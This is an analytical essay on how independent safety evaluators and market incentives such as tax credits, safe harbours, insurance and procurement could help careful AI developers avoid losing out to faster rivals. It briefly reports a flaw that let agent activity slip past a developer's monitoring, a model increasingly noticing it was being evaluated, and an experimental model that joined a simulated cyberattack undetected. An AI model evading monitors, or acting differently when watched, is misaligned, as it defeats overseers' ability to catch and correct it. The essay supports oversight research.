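# Independent safety staff and market advantages for safety-oriented AI companies

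## Why a careful AI developer can lose ground, and two kinds of remedy

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies compete for customers, researchers, investors and computing power, and each still decides largely for itself how long to test a model and when to release it. A safety-oriented developer gives up more speed or revenue for safety than its rivals do. Judging whether a company fits that description requires evidence beyond its own publicity.

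Being careful takes resources, so a careful company may lose ground to a careless rival. Two kinds of measure are meant to prevent this. The first is staffing independence, the degree to which someone other than the company's management hires, pays and dismisses the people who check safety, and lets them publish. The second is market advantage, which a company has when its safety practices bring it lower costs, more sales, easier recruitment, less legal exposure or better access to computing power. Either might protect one careful company without changing what its competitors do, so the effect on competitors needs separate study.

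### Why developers may spend too little on safety

Most companies have some reason to make safe products. In the usual economic account, buyers who know how safe a product is, and who prefer safety, pay less for a dangerous one, and courts and regulators add penalties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes these incentives and argues that all of them appear weaker for AI than for other industries.

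Much of the harm from AI products falls on people who never bought them. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats this as a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Their example is an AI system that helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, which harms the victim rather than the customer. Newer cases involve AI agents, which act on computer systems with little supervision. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), points to agents that hacked into government data and swarmed into outside repositories. Victims can sue, but Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice when the developer, the application builder, the deployer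 and the user all share responsibility. A company also can't pay out more than it has, which gives it reason to give too little weight to the worst accidents.

Buyers also cannot see how safe an AI system is, because the developer discloses only part of what it knows about what went into training, what problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer to someone trying to judge aviation software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, describes the result, which economists call adverse selection. A responsible developer pays for real precautions while a less cautious one makes similar claims for less money, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the responsible one more. The proposal also describes a conflict of interest inside the developer, where safety teams can come under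 pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date.

Finally, delay weakens a company's market position. The first company to release a product can win customers who then find switching a nuisance, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which he said the company's safety work made harder to bear. Amodei has an interest in saying this, though the pressure is plausible. The size of the first-mover advantage is less certain. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and from its mistakes with customers. Where that holds, a company gains less by cutting corners to release early.

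These failures do not affect every kind of risk equally. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of these errors, and competition generally drives them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of its safety work. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws a compatible distinction, finding far less evidence of market distortion for frequent, minor accidents than for rare, enormous ones. The case for intervening is therefore strongest where accidents are rare and third parties bear the losses.

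### The safety tax and the two races

The safety tax, which researchers also call the alignment tax, is the speed, performance or money that a developer gives up to make its system safer. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the best case as a tax of zero, where nobody has any reason to deploy the unsafe version.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds. The performance tax is whatever the safer model does worse. He proposed measuring it by the extra computing power the model needs to match its unsafe counterpart, so a model that must produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. The development tax covers staff, computing and human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, he guessed that this was 5 to 20% of what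 its predecessor GPT-3 had cost to develop. The third tax is time to deployment, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for the models that came after. These figures are now old, but his point about competition does not depend on them. Customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily, so he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

The tax can also be negative. On average, human raters significantly preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, because the smaller one had been trained to be useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests adding synthetic documents to training data, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities and argues that developers are more likely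 to adopt methods with a low tax. Such methods reduce a careful developer's disadvantage even before anyone designs a reward or an inspection.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each developer cuts safety because the others do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says this race starts when safety becomes a competitive disadvantage. A company that cuts safety then improves its own expected position and worsens everyone else's, so the others feel pressure to match the cut. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race in this way. According to Askell and colleagues, this is most likely because regulation, liability and buyers have made safety failures expensive for the companies. In a race to the top, one developer's better safety practice pushes rivals to match it. Anthropic has said it hopes to start one.

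### A game with two companies

A small game shows how the incentives interact. Two companies each choose to be careful or fast. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A is fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 3 by being fast and 1 by being careful. Being fast is better by 2 either way, and the same holds for B, so both choose fast and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Trust does not change this, because if A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A expects 5*p* + 1 from being careful and 5*p* + 3 from being fast, which is still 2 more.

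An open advantage is a bonus for being careful that goes to any company that meets a standard, as with a government purchasing rule that every supplier can satisfy. If the bonus is above 2, being careful is the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. With a bonus of 3, both companies are careful and each gets 9.

A reserved advantage goes to a named company, such as a contract set aside for A. A bonus of 3 still makes A careful. But it doesn't change B's payoff from any combination of choices, so B still prefers to be fast. A ends up with 4 and B with 8, up from 3 each, so B gains more from A's bonus than A does. Even if the bonus consisted of customers taken from B, B would make the same choice, because it would lose the same amount whether careful or fast. A loss changes B's behaviour only if B can avoid some of it by being careful.

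The game leaves out accidents. Suppose each fast company adds an expected loss *L* to both companies, through a scandal or a disaster. Going fast then lowers a company's own payoff by *L*, so if *L* exceeds 2, being careful is the better choice even without a bonus. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect this choice, because it isn't part of the companies' payoffs. Companies may also disagree about how large *L* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would ruin every competitor, so safety testing not only delays a company but also helps determine whether it ends in profit or ruin.

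The single-round game also leaves out changes in who leads. A large enough reserved advantage might put the careful company so far ahead that its rival's haste matters less, or it might frighten the rival into cutting back further on safety. Formal race models are designed to work out which. Real companies also meet repeatedly and can respond to one another's moves, which Askell and colleagues expect to make cooperation easier than a single round suggests. The payoffs can change too. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

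### Five questions about independence

An open advantage works only if someone can tell careful companies from fast ones. If a fast company can pass as careful and collect the bonus, the gap of 2 in favour of fast companies returns. If a checker exposes it half the time, the bonus must exceed 4 instead of 2. A less reliable checker therefore requires a larger bonus, and a checker who answers to the company is less likely to be reliable. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier developers now largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. The independence of safety staff can be judged by five questions, and one arrangement can do well on some and badly on others.

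A company that picks its own checker can shop around for a favorable verdict. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency went to another.

The banks also paid for those ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor may still hope for more work from the same client.

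The independence of safety staff depends partly on who can dismiss them, since an employee who is dismissed loses a job. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that outside researchers who probe models similarly risk losing access to them or facing legal threats. Some institutions give a third party a say in dismissals. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on user content, has separate trustees who must consent before a member's contract ends.

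A checker's access can range from the public product alone to employee-like access, meaning access to internal systems, documents and staff close to what the developer's own safety staff have. An embedded evaluator, a person from an outside organisation who works inside a developer for an extended period, would normally need something close to employee-like access. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September 2026 to take in evaluators with this level of access.

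A company may control what an evaluator publishes through a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's report before it comes out. The information it removes may be dangerous, secret, or merely embarrassing. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already arisen around the September commitments.

An embedded evaluator might see nearly everything but be allowed to disclose very little, while a university researcher can publish freely but can study the product only from outside. Even a checker who scores well on all five questions cannot stop a release unless a law, a contract or the company's own rules give them that power. Audits also take time and money, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if only responsible developers submit to them, those developers will fall further behind competitors that do not.

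### How a measure could reach rivals

A measure adopted at one company can affect the others by at least four routes, and they do not all lead towards more safety.

Imitation is the simplest remedy. A rival copies a practice because it turns out to be cheap or useful, or because refusing would look bad. Auditors who work with several developers could speed this up by carrying good methods from one to the next. But a rival may copy the published policy without the staff who would enforce it.

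Competition for customers and staff puts more pressure on rivals, because a rival that does nothing loses business or employees. It works only if buyers or employees can see the difference in safety, care about it and are able to switch companies. Rivals must also be able to win them back by improving their own safety. This condition distinguishes an open advantage from a reserved one.

An advantage that moves a careful company ahead could make the rest of the field less careful, because rivals feel pressure to catch up whatever the leader's intentions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, when one company announces a breakthrough, others often respond with quick releases and cut short their planned evaluations.

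Free riding is harder to judge. Safety research has high upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to competitors, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives as a reason why companies do too little of it. Companies also share the industry's reputation, so each gains when the others avoid a disaster. Benefiting from that reputation doesn't make a rival safer, but using a careful company's published method in its own model does, even if the rival spends less on research. A cut in a rival's safety budget is therefore weak evidence that it has become less safe, unless its models and practices have also got worse.

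## Designs for making safety staff independent

The person who checks an AI company's safety may be an employee, a director, a visitor from another organisation or a civil servant. The answers to the five questions about independence differ between these arrangements, and no arrangement does well on all five. The table shows how each one usually does, though a particular contract, charter or law can improve on this.

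| | Protected employees | Board-level body | Embedded outside evaluators | Government evaluators on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | Management, perhaps with the board's approval | Directors, trustees or shareholders | The company | A public agency |
| **Who pays** | The company | The company | The company, donors or a shared fund | Taxpayers or a levy |
| **Who can remove them** | Management, within limits | Depends on the charter | The company, by ending the contract | The agency |
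| **What they can see** | Internal systems, every day | What managers and staff report | Internal systems, if the contract allows | Whatever the law compels |
| **Who controls publication** | Management | The company | The evaluator, subject to a redaction right | The agency, subject to secrecy rules |

### Employees with special protection

The simplest design keeps safety staff on the payroll but limits managers' power over them. The head of safety reports to the board of directors, so the executive who wants to release a model doesn't also evaluate the head of safety's performance. The board sets the team's budget a year or more ahead. The budget includes computing power as well as money, because safety tests need the same chips that product teams want. The board must also approve the dismissal of any team member.

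Whistleblower law adds protection from outside the company by giving employees a legal claim if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would have extended the leading state rules against such retaliation nationwide, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

This design's main strength is that employees have access to internal systems through their jobs. Whistleblower law protects staff who warn about a danger, but it doesn't entitle them to publish routine test results. Managers can also sideline people without dismissing them, and staff who own company shares may lose money when a release is delayed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes a related problem with making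 one senior employee responsible for safety findings. That person may have reasons to play down bad news, or too little influence with the board to force an expensive fix.

### Board committees and trusts

Protected employees need someone above management to report to. In 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors, and its trustees hold no financial stake in the company. The trust works more slowly than the committee because it acts by choosing the people who supervise the managers.

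A chief executive cannot easily remove a director or a trustee, so directors and trustees are better protected from dismissal than ordinary staff. They have less access to information, though, because they do not do the testing themselves and depend on managers, staff or outsiders to tell them what is going on. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat both as people an evaluator can go to with a serious concern that management has not resolved. They warn that this works only if the directors or trustees are independent enough and have the authority to compel action. There also needs to be a clear threshold for when a concern should reach them, which the paper does not specify.

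### Embedded evaluators and GovAI's seven questions

Outside organisations have mostly tested AI models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model over the internet, which reveals little about how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic examining how the company monitors its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, making review much less likely. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues use cases like this to argue for embedded evaluators, and set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before work begins.

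The paper recommends that evaluators examine at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions restrict them, and whether models behave as their developers intend. Examining the last may require access to training as well as to the finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the final version will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. A model may show warning signs midway through training and hide them by the end. Charnock and colleagues cite a measurement of OpenAI's o3 model, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation 2% of the time at first and more than 20% of the time later in the same training run.

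Evaluators can gather evidence by testing systems directly, questioning staff and reading internal records. The proposal is to use all three, because each is a check on the others. An interview may reveal that staff ignore a written procedure, and a direct test may show that a safeguard fails even when staff follow the procedure. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the company refuses a request, it should explain why.

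An assessment with a fixed length is easy to plan, but it can end just as evaluators find something unexpected. It could instead continue until they have answered agreed questions, though its cost would be harder to predict. The paper recommends a continuous presence, because developers change their models, permissions and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the people they assess, so colleagues who work elsewhere could periodically review their findings.

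**When should shorter assessments take place?** A company that decides case by case can invite evaluators when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to tidy up before each visit. Reviews after a major change or incident focus effort where risk has risen, but evaluators often depend on the company to tell them about these events. Surprise visits give a truer picture of normal practice but are hard to combine with vetting and supervised access. Where a continuous presence is not yet possible, the authors suggest regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after serious events.

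Evaluators should control the text of their reports and disclose conflicts of interest. They should have no significant commercial ties to the company, and their pay should not depend on their findings. The company should promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The authors also discuss making evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed or at one of its competitors. They reject a blanket ban on evaluators with past connections to developers, because too few other people have the expertise.

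The paper recommends a detailed public report at least every three months, covering evidence, limitations and conclusions. The company would have a narrow right to redact the report, and evaluators would state whether any removal affects their conclusions. The company would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for declining the others. The paper also considers an exit clause that would let a company block publication entirely. This might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but it would also let that developer hide the most important findings. The paper concludes that companies should guarantee not to block publication.

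Assessment findings should go first to a named senior employee who is accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved ones should go to the board or a similar body. The authors also want a way to report to government, though they accept that this will be hard to set up while assessments are voluntary.

These recommendations draw on practice in other industries and on only two short assessments inside AI companies, the three weeks at Anthropic and a six-day investigation at OpenAI. The authors' view that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks is therefore a judgement with little experience behind it. The terms also protect evaluators better during a contract than at its end, because the company can choose someone else next time unless a law or a longer commitment prevents it.

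### How the evaluators' own conditions differ

Three days before GovAI published its paper, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The two documents agree on editorial control, access equal to that of senior staff, and a ban on payment tied to findings. The agreement is less striking because Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the GovAI paper, also signed the letter. Several other signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they know the work but also have a stake in it.

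The letter calls for funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident they can continue after an unflattering report. Charnock and colleagues rule out payments tied to results but propose no such arrangement. The letter also asks each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. The GovAI paper treats using more than one organisation mainly as a way to fill gaps in expertise.

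The Forum also wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with the board from the start, while GovAI's procedure begins with a senior employee and reserves the board for serious or unresolved matters. The Forum's version gives management less opportunity to soften a finding, but GovAI's is more specific about follow-up because it makes a named person accountable for the company's response. The letter sets no reporting schedule or minimum length of stay, so a company could meet its conditions with a single visit.

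The Forum would give a company a limited time to make redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a somewhat different list, which includes anything legally privileged or commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues describe his list as similar to their own limits. He would not let a company remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but a finding that would drive away customers is arguably both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. Someone other than the company would need to settle such cases.

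Apollo Research, an evaluator, has published norms for its own conduct. It bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research. The bar covers individuals' shareholdings, which matter in a field where people move between developers and evaluators, but not an organisation's hope of winning another contract. Apollo also shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. This makes it safer for companies to give Apollo access, but is in tension with the Forum's wish for evidence that outsiders can check.

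### Government evaluators on site

A law could stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators. The clearest American proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives are preparing. They published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December (announcement carried by Targeted News Service).

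*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also promised civil penalties. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

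Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent verification organisations. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to retain an organisation certified by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Cybersecurity Dive reported. Certification can exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators, but a company can still shop around among the certified ones. California lawmakers are considering stationing independent auditors inside companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

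Whether officials would do the work better depends partly on how many there are. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, suggests that while there are only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. It was commenting on a different federal framework, in which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore do little to restrain developers, even if it were legally independent. The Commerce Secretary's power to block a release has a different weakness, because the Secretary is a political appointee and may want American companies to move quickly.

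### Who pays the evaluators

Most proposals let the company pay its evaluators and try to limit the resulting conflict of interest. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in 2026 would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This condition would remove the crudest incentive, a bonus for a favorable report.

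An evaluator paid a fixed fee still has an interest in winning future work. Suppose it earns $10 million a year from one developer and expects a 10% chance of losing the next contract after a mild report, but a 40% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report would then cost it $3 million more in expected income than the mild one. An evaluator with many clients could bear that loss more easily, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

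Donations can end an evaluator's dependence on clients. They can also fund work that no company would commission, such as a study of a developer that refuses to cooperate. But the evaluator then depends on its donors' priorities and their willingness to keep giving. A foundation worried about pandemics may pay for tests of biological knowledge and neglect fraud. Some donors may also have investments in AI companies or friends who run them, so an evaluator should disclose its donors as carefully as its clients.

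A pooled levy collects money from all developers and pays evaluators from a common fund. If whoever runs the fund also assigns the evaluators, a harsh report need not threaten an evaluator's next contract, and the $3 million cost in the example can disappear. If each company still picks its own evaluator, most of that cost remains, because the company can switch to another. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a reform that changed both payment and assignment. Under a levy, evaluators depend on the industry as a whole, which may lobby to keep the fund small or to influence its managers. The levy probably has to be compulsory, since a careless developer has little reason to contribute. A compulsory levy also helps careful developers by making their rivals share the cost of inspection.

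Funding a safety agency from general taxes makes it financially dependent on politicians instead of industry. A legislature can cut its budget, and a new administration can change its leaders or priorities. Public salaries may also be too low to attract people whom developers want to hire. A levy on developers that goes directly to the agency would make it less dependent on annual budget decisions, but its income would then rise and fall with the industry it inspects.

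### What would make a rival change course

An honest evaluator inside one company does not by itself give another company a reason to be careful. In the two-company game, placing an evaluator inside company A does not change B's payoffs, so B still prefers to be fast. Evaluators in both companies would not change either company's choice if their reports stayed private and nobody had to act on them. A company's choice changes only if being fast lowers its payoff enough, either because customers compare the reports and switch to a competitor or because a regulator imposes a penalty.

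One-sided publication could even make matters worse. If A publishes a list of its faults and B doesn't let evaluators in, a casual reader may conclude that B is safer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that don't take part.

Outsiders can compare companies only if evaluators ask similar questions with similar access. The two assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI could not support a ranking, because one tested a monitoring system and the other investigated an incident. METR came closer to a comparison in a separate report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered a detailed questionnaire. Charnock and colleagues suggest a standard rating system for evaluations with similar enough scope and methods. Common reporting rules would also help. Innovation, Science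 and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes principles intended to make results from different evaluators easier to compare.

The alternative is to attach consequences to the findings, which requires no ranking. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain grave harms would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would let the government stop a release. A company facing either law would have a reason to fix problems early, even if its customers never read a safety report.

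Besides prompting comparisons or consequences, independent staff can also affect rivals by publishing findings that make safety work easier. A developer that reads how METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring can look for the same flaw in its own. It has a selfish reason to look, because safety incidents can hurt the developer itself. OpenAI said that one incident involving its internal models had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that competitors learn about one another's safety methods mainly through published work, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. This kind of learning will spread fixes that take little time or money, but it gives a company much less reason to adopt a precaution that would delay a valuable product.

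Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, also raises a more basic objection to the enthusiasm for auditing. An auditor needs a claim to check and a standard to check it against, and she argues that both are inadequate for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies make claims too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Charnock and colleagues report a supporting case, in which Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in an experimental model that readily took part in a simulated cyberattack.

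Cotra concludes that outside investigators should for now focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evidence and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to their hosts. She accepts that this has limits. METR's report on the OpenAI incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

Her objection is strongest against a rule that a model must be "safe enough" before release, and it applies directly to the SAFE AI Act's government standards. It is weaker against narrower checks. An evaluator doesn't need a settled theory of how AI might escape control to establish whether a monitoring system covers the activity a company says it covers, or whether the company ran a test it promised to run. Penalties could begin with failures of that kind, though even those penalties might make evidence harder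 to obtain. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions out of evaluators' sight. Employees would be more tempted to do so if a frank remark could delay a release.

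## Designs for giving safer companies a market advantage

An evaluator's report gives a rival little reason to change unless the findings affect its profits. Governments, insurers and suppliers can tie profits to those findings in several ways. The table shows the usual form of each, though the details of a law or contract can turn an open advantage into a reserved one.

| Instrument | Who grants it | What the company must show | What it gains | Open or reserved |
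|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax credit** | Legislature, through the tax authority | Spending on safety research | Lower tax | Open |
| **Safe harbour** | Legislature, usually through a certifier | A model that meets a standard | Less exposure to lawsuits | Open |
| **Insurance discount** | Insurer | Practices that reduce expected claims | Lower premium | Open, if insurers treat applicants alike |
| **Purchasing preference** | Government buyer | A product that meets a standard | Sales | Open, unless only one supplier can qualify |
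| **Computing power** | Government, cloud provider or chip maker | Good safety practice, or a plan to use the chips for testing | Cheaper or earlier access | Often reserved, because supply is limited |
| **Permission to coordinate** | Legislature or competition authority | Joint work that addresses a safety risk | Less exposure to antitrust claims | Open to companies the group admits |

### Tax credits and recapture

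*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, says that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of dollars on making their systems more powerful for every dollar they spend on safety. The article argues that ordinary regulation is largely unavailable in the United States because its opponents see it as a handicap for American firms alone. A tax credit avoids this objection because it makes safety research more profitable without making other research less profitable.

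Two of the three proposed measures are a research credit and a consumer incentive. The research credit would reduce a company's tax bill when it spends money on safety research. The consumer incentive would reward people who buy secure AI products. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), an earlier draft of the proposal, compares the consumer incentive to tax breaks for energy efficiency. The buyer would get the money, but the developer would gain sales by having its product certified.

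Under the third measure, which TaxProf Blog calls recapture, a company would repay its earlier tax benefits if its systems caused significant safety failures. The company would also pay a surcharge for preventable risks, such as releasing a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure. The money would fund independent safety research and better tests.

Recapture can only affect companies that have claimed the credit, so only the surcharge would affect a careless rival that never applied. But a surcharge is a new cost for American developers, which brings back the political objection that the credit was meant to avoid. In *Catalytic Regulation* (AI Frontiers, April 2026), Arbel recommends tax credits and purchasing incentives partly because they impose no compliance costs.

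Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a simpler incentive, which Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) describes as a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish its findings. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) adds a ten-year limit, so that Congress would have to review whether the credit worked.

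The publication rule would help rivals directly, because they could use the research in their own models. The spending rule is meant to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway, but it rewards increases in spending rather than the amount spent. A company that spent a steady $500 million a year would get nothing, while one that raised its spending from $10 million to $11 million would qualify.

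### A month's delay in numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a finished model for one more month. In this invented example, the testing would cost $40 million in staff and computing, and the model would have earned $200 million in profit during that month. If the company never recovers that profit, waiting costs it $240 million.

A 25% credit on testing costs gives the developer back $10 million. Its insurer also takes 20% off its $50 million annual liability premium for the extra testing, which saves another $10 million. The developer is still $220 million worse off than if it had released the model at once.

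A more generous credit would not change the decision. Even a 100% credit would cover only the $40 million the company spent, and most of the cost is lost profit. Delay costs about $6.7 million a day, so the original credit and the discount together are worth three days of delay.

If the tests can run alongside other work without delaying the release, the cost is $40 million, and the two incentives cover half of it. If the tests do delay the release but customers wait, and the company later recovers nine-tenths of the lost profit, the delay adds $20 million and the incentives cover a third of the $60 million total. Incentives of this size would probably increase research and testing that fit within the schedule, but they would rarely persuade a company to wait when being first is valuable. The calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing an accident, which could be worth far more than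 $220 million to society, though the developer will count only the share of the damage it expects to pay for.

### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

Protection from lawsuits can be worth more than a tax credit, because one serious accident could cost a company billions. SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered this protection. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would choose private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

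The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, uses a self-driving car example to illustrate the danger. In the example, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the victim's family cannot sue the company or the developer. The committee also argued that certified developers would have little financial reason to do more than keep their certificates. Businesses using their systems might avoid looking for dangers, since knowing about one could make a later accident seem intentional.

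These objections apply to any broad safe harbour, which rewards a company for reaching the standard but removes much of the reward for going beyond it. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, told the committee that immunity was unnecessary. A developer can already argue in court that it followed an independent standard, and the court can decide whether the standard was good enough.

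In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume a certified developer had taken due care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. That would have kept some legal advantage for certified developers while letting victims sue. By January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption. TechNet, a technology trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

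Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. The final summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no protection from liability. Under the bill, a state agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Senator McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

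California has set up a system of checkers without the legal reward that was meant to attract companies to it. The Judiciary Committee had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough to attract them. If it isn't, the companies that volunteer will mostly be those that expect to do well when checked.

### Insurance priced on safety practice

An insurer has a stronger reason than a certifier to judge safety accurately, because it loses money when it is wrong. If better monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer's expected annual cost falls by $5 million. Competition between insurers should pass much of that saving to the developer as a lower premium. Any developer that adopts the monitoring can ask for the same discount.

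To price a policy correctly, insurers need evidence about how often accidents happen and which practices prevent them. They can get this fairly quickly for common failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Premiums are also unaffected by losses above the policy's maximum payout and by harms for which nobody can successfully sue.

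A careless developer may go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it. Lawmakers who want insurers to encourage safety should also be wary of broad safe harbours. If victims can't sue a certified company, its insurer has few claims to pay and little reason to charge more for poor practice.

### Government purchasing and computing power

A government buyer can refuse products that fall below a safety standard, or give extra credit to bids that exceed it. The resulting contract can be worth much more to a developer than a tax credit. In the example above, a contract with more than $220 million in profit would justify the extra month of testing, provided the developer couldn't win the contract without that testing. This incentive has no effect on a developer that doesn't want to sell to the government.

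A strict rule can also delay the government's own work. California's SB 892 would have required a state department to write a purchasing standard for automated decision systems, which are programs that assist or replace human decision-making, and barred state agencies from buying such systems until the standard was ready. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, saying that parts of it would delay existing projects and raise their costs. Giving safer bids extra credit would avoid a freeze on purchases, but an unsafe product could still win if its price were low enough.

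Purchasing rules are open to competition only if several suppliers can realistically meet them. A government can also use its buying power against a developer's safety limits, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

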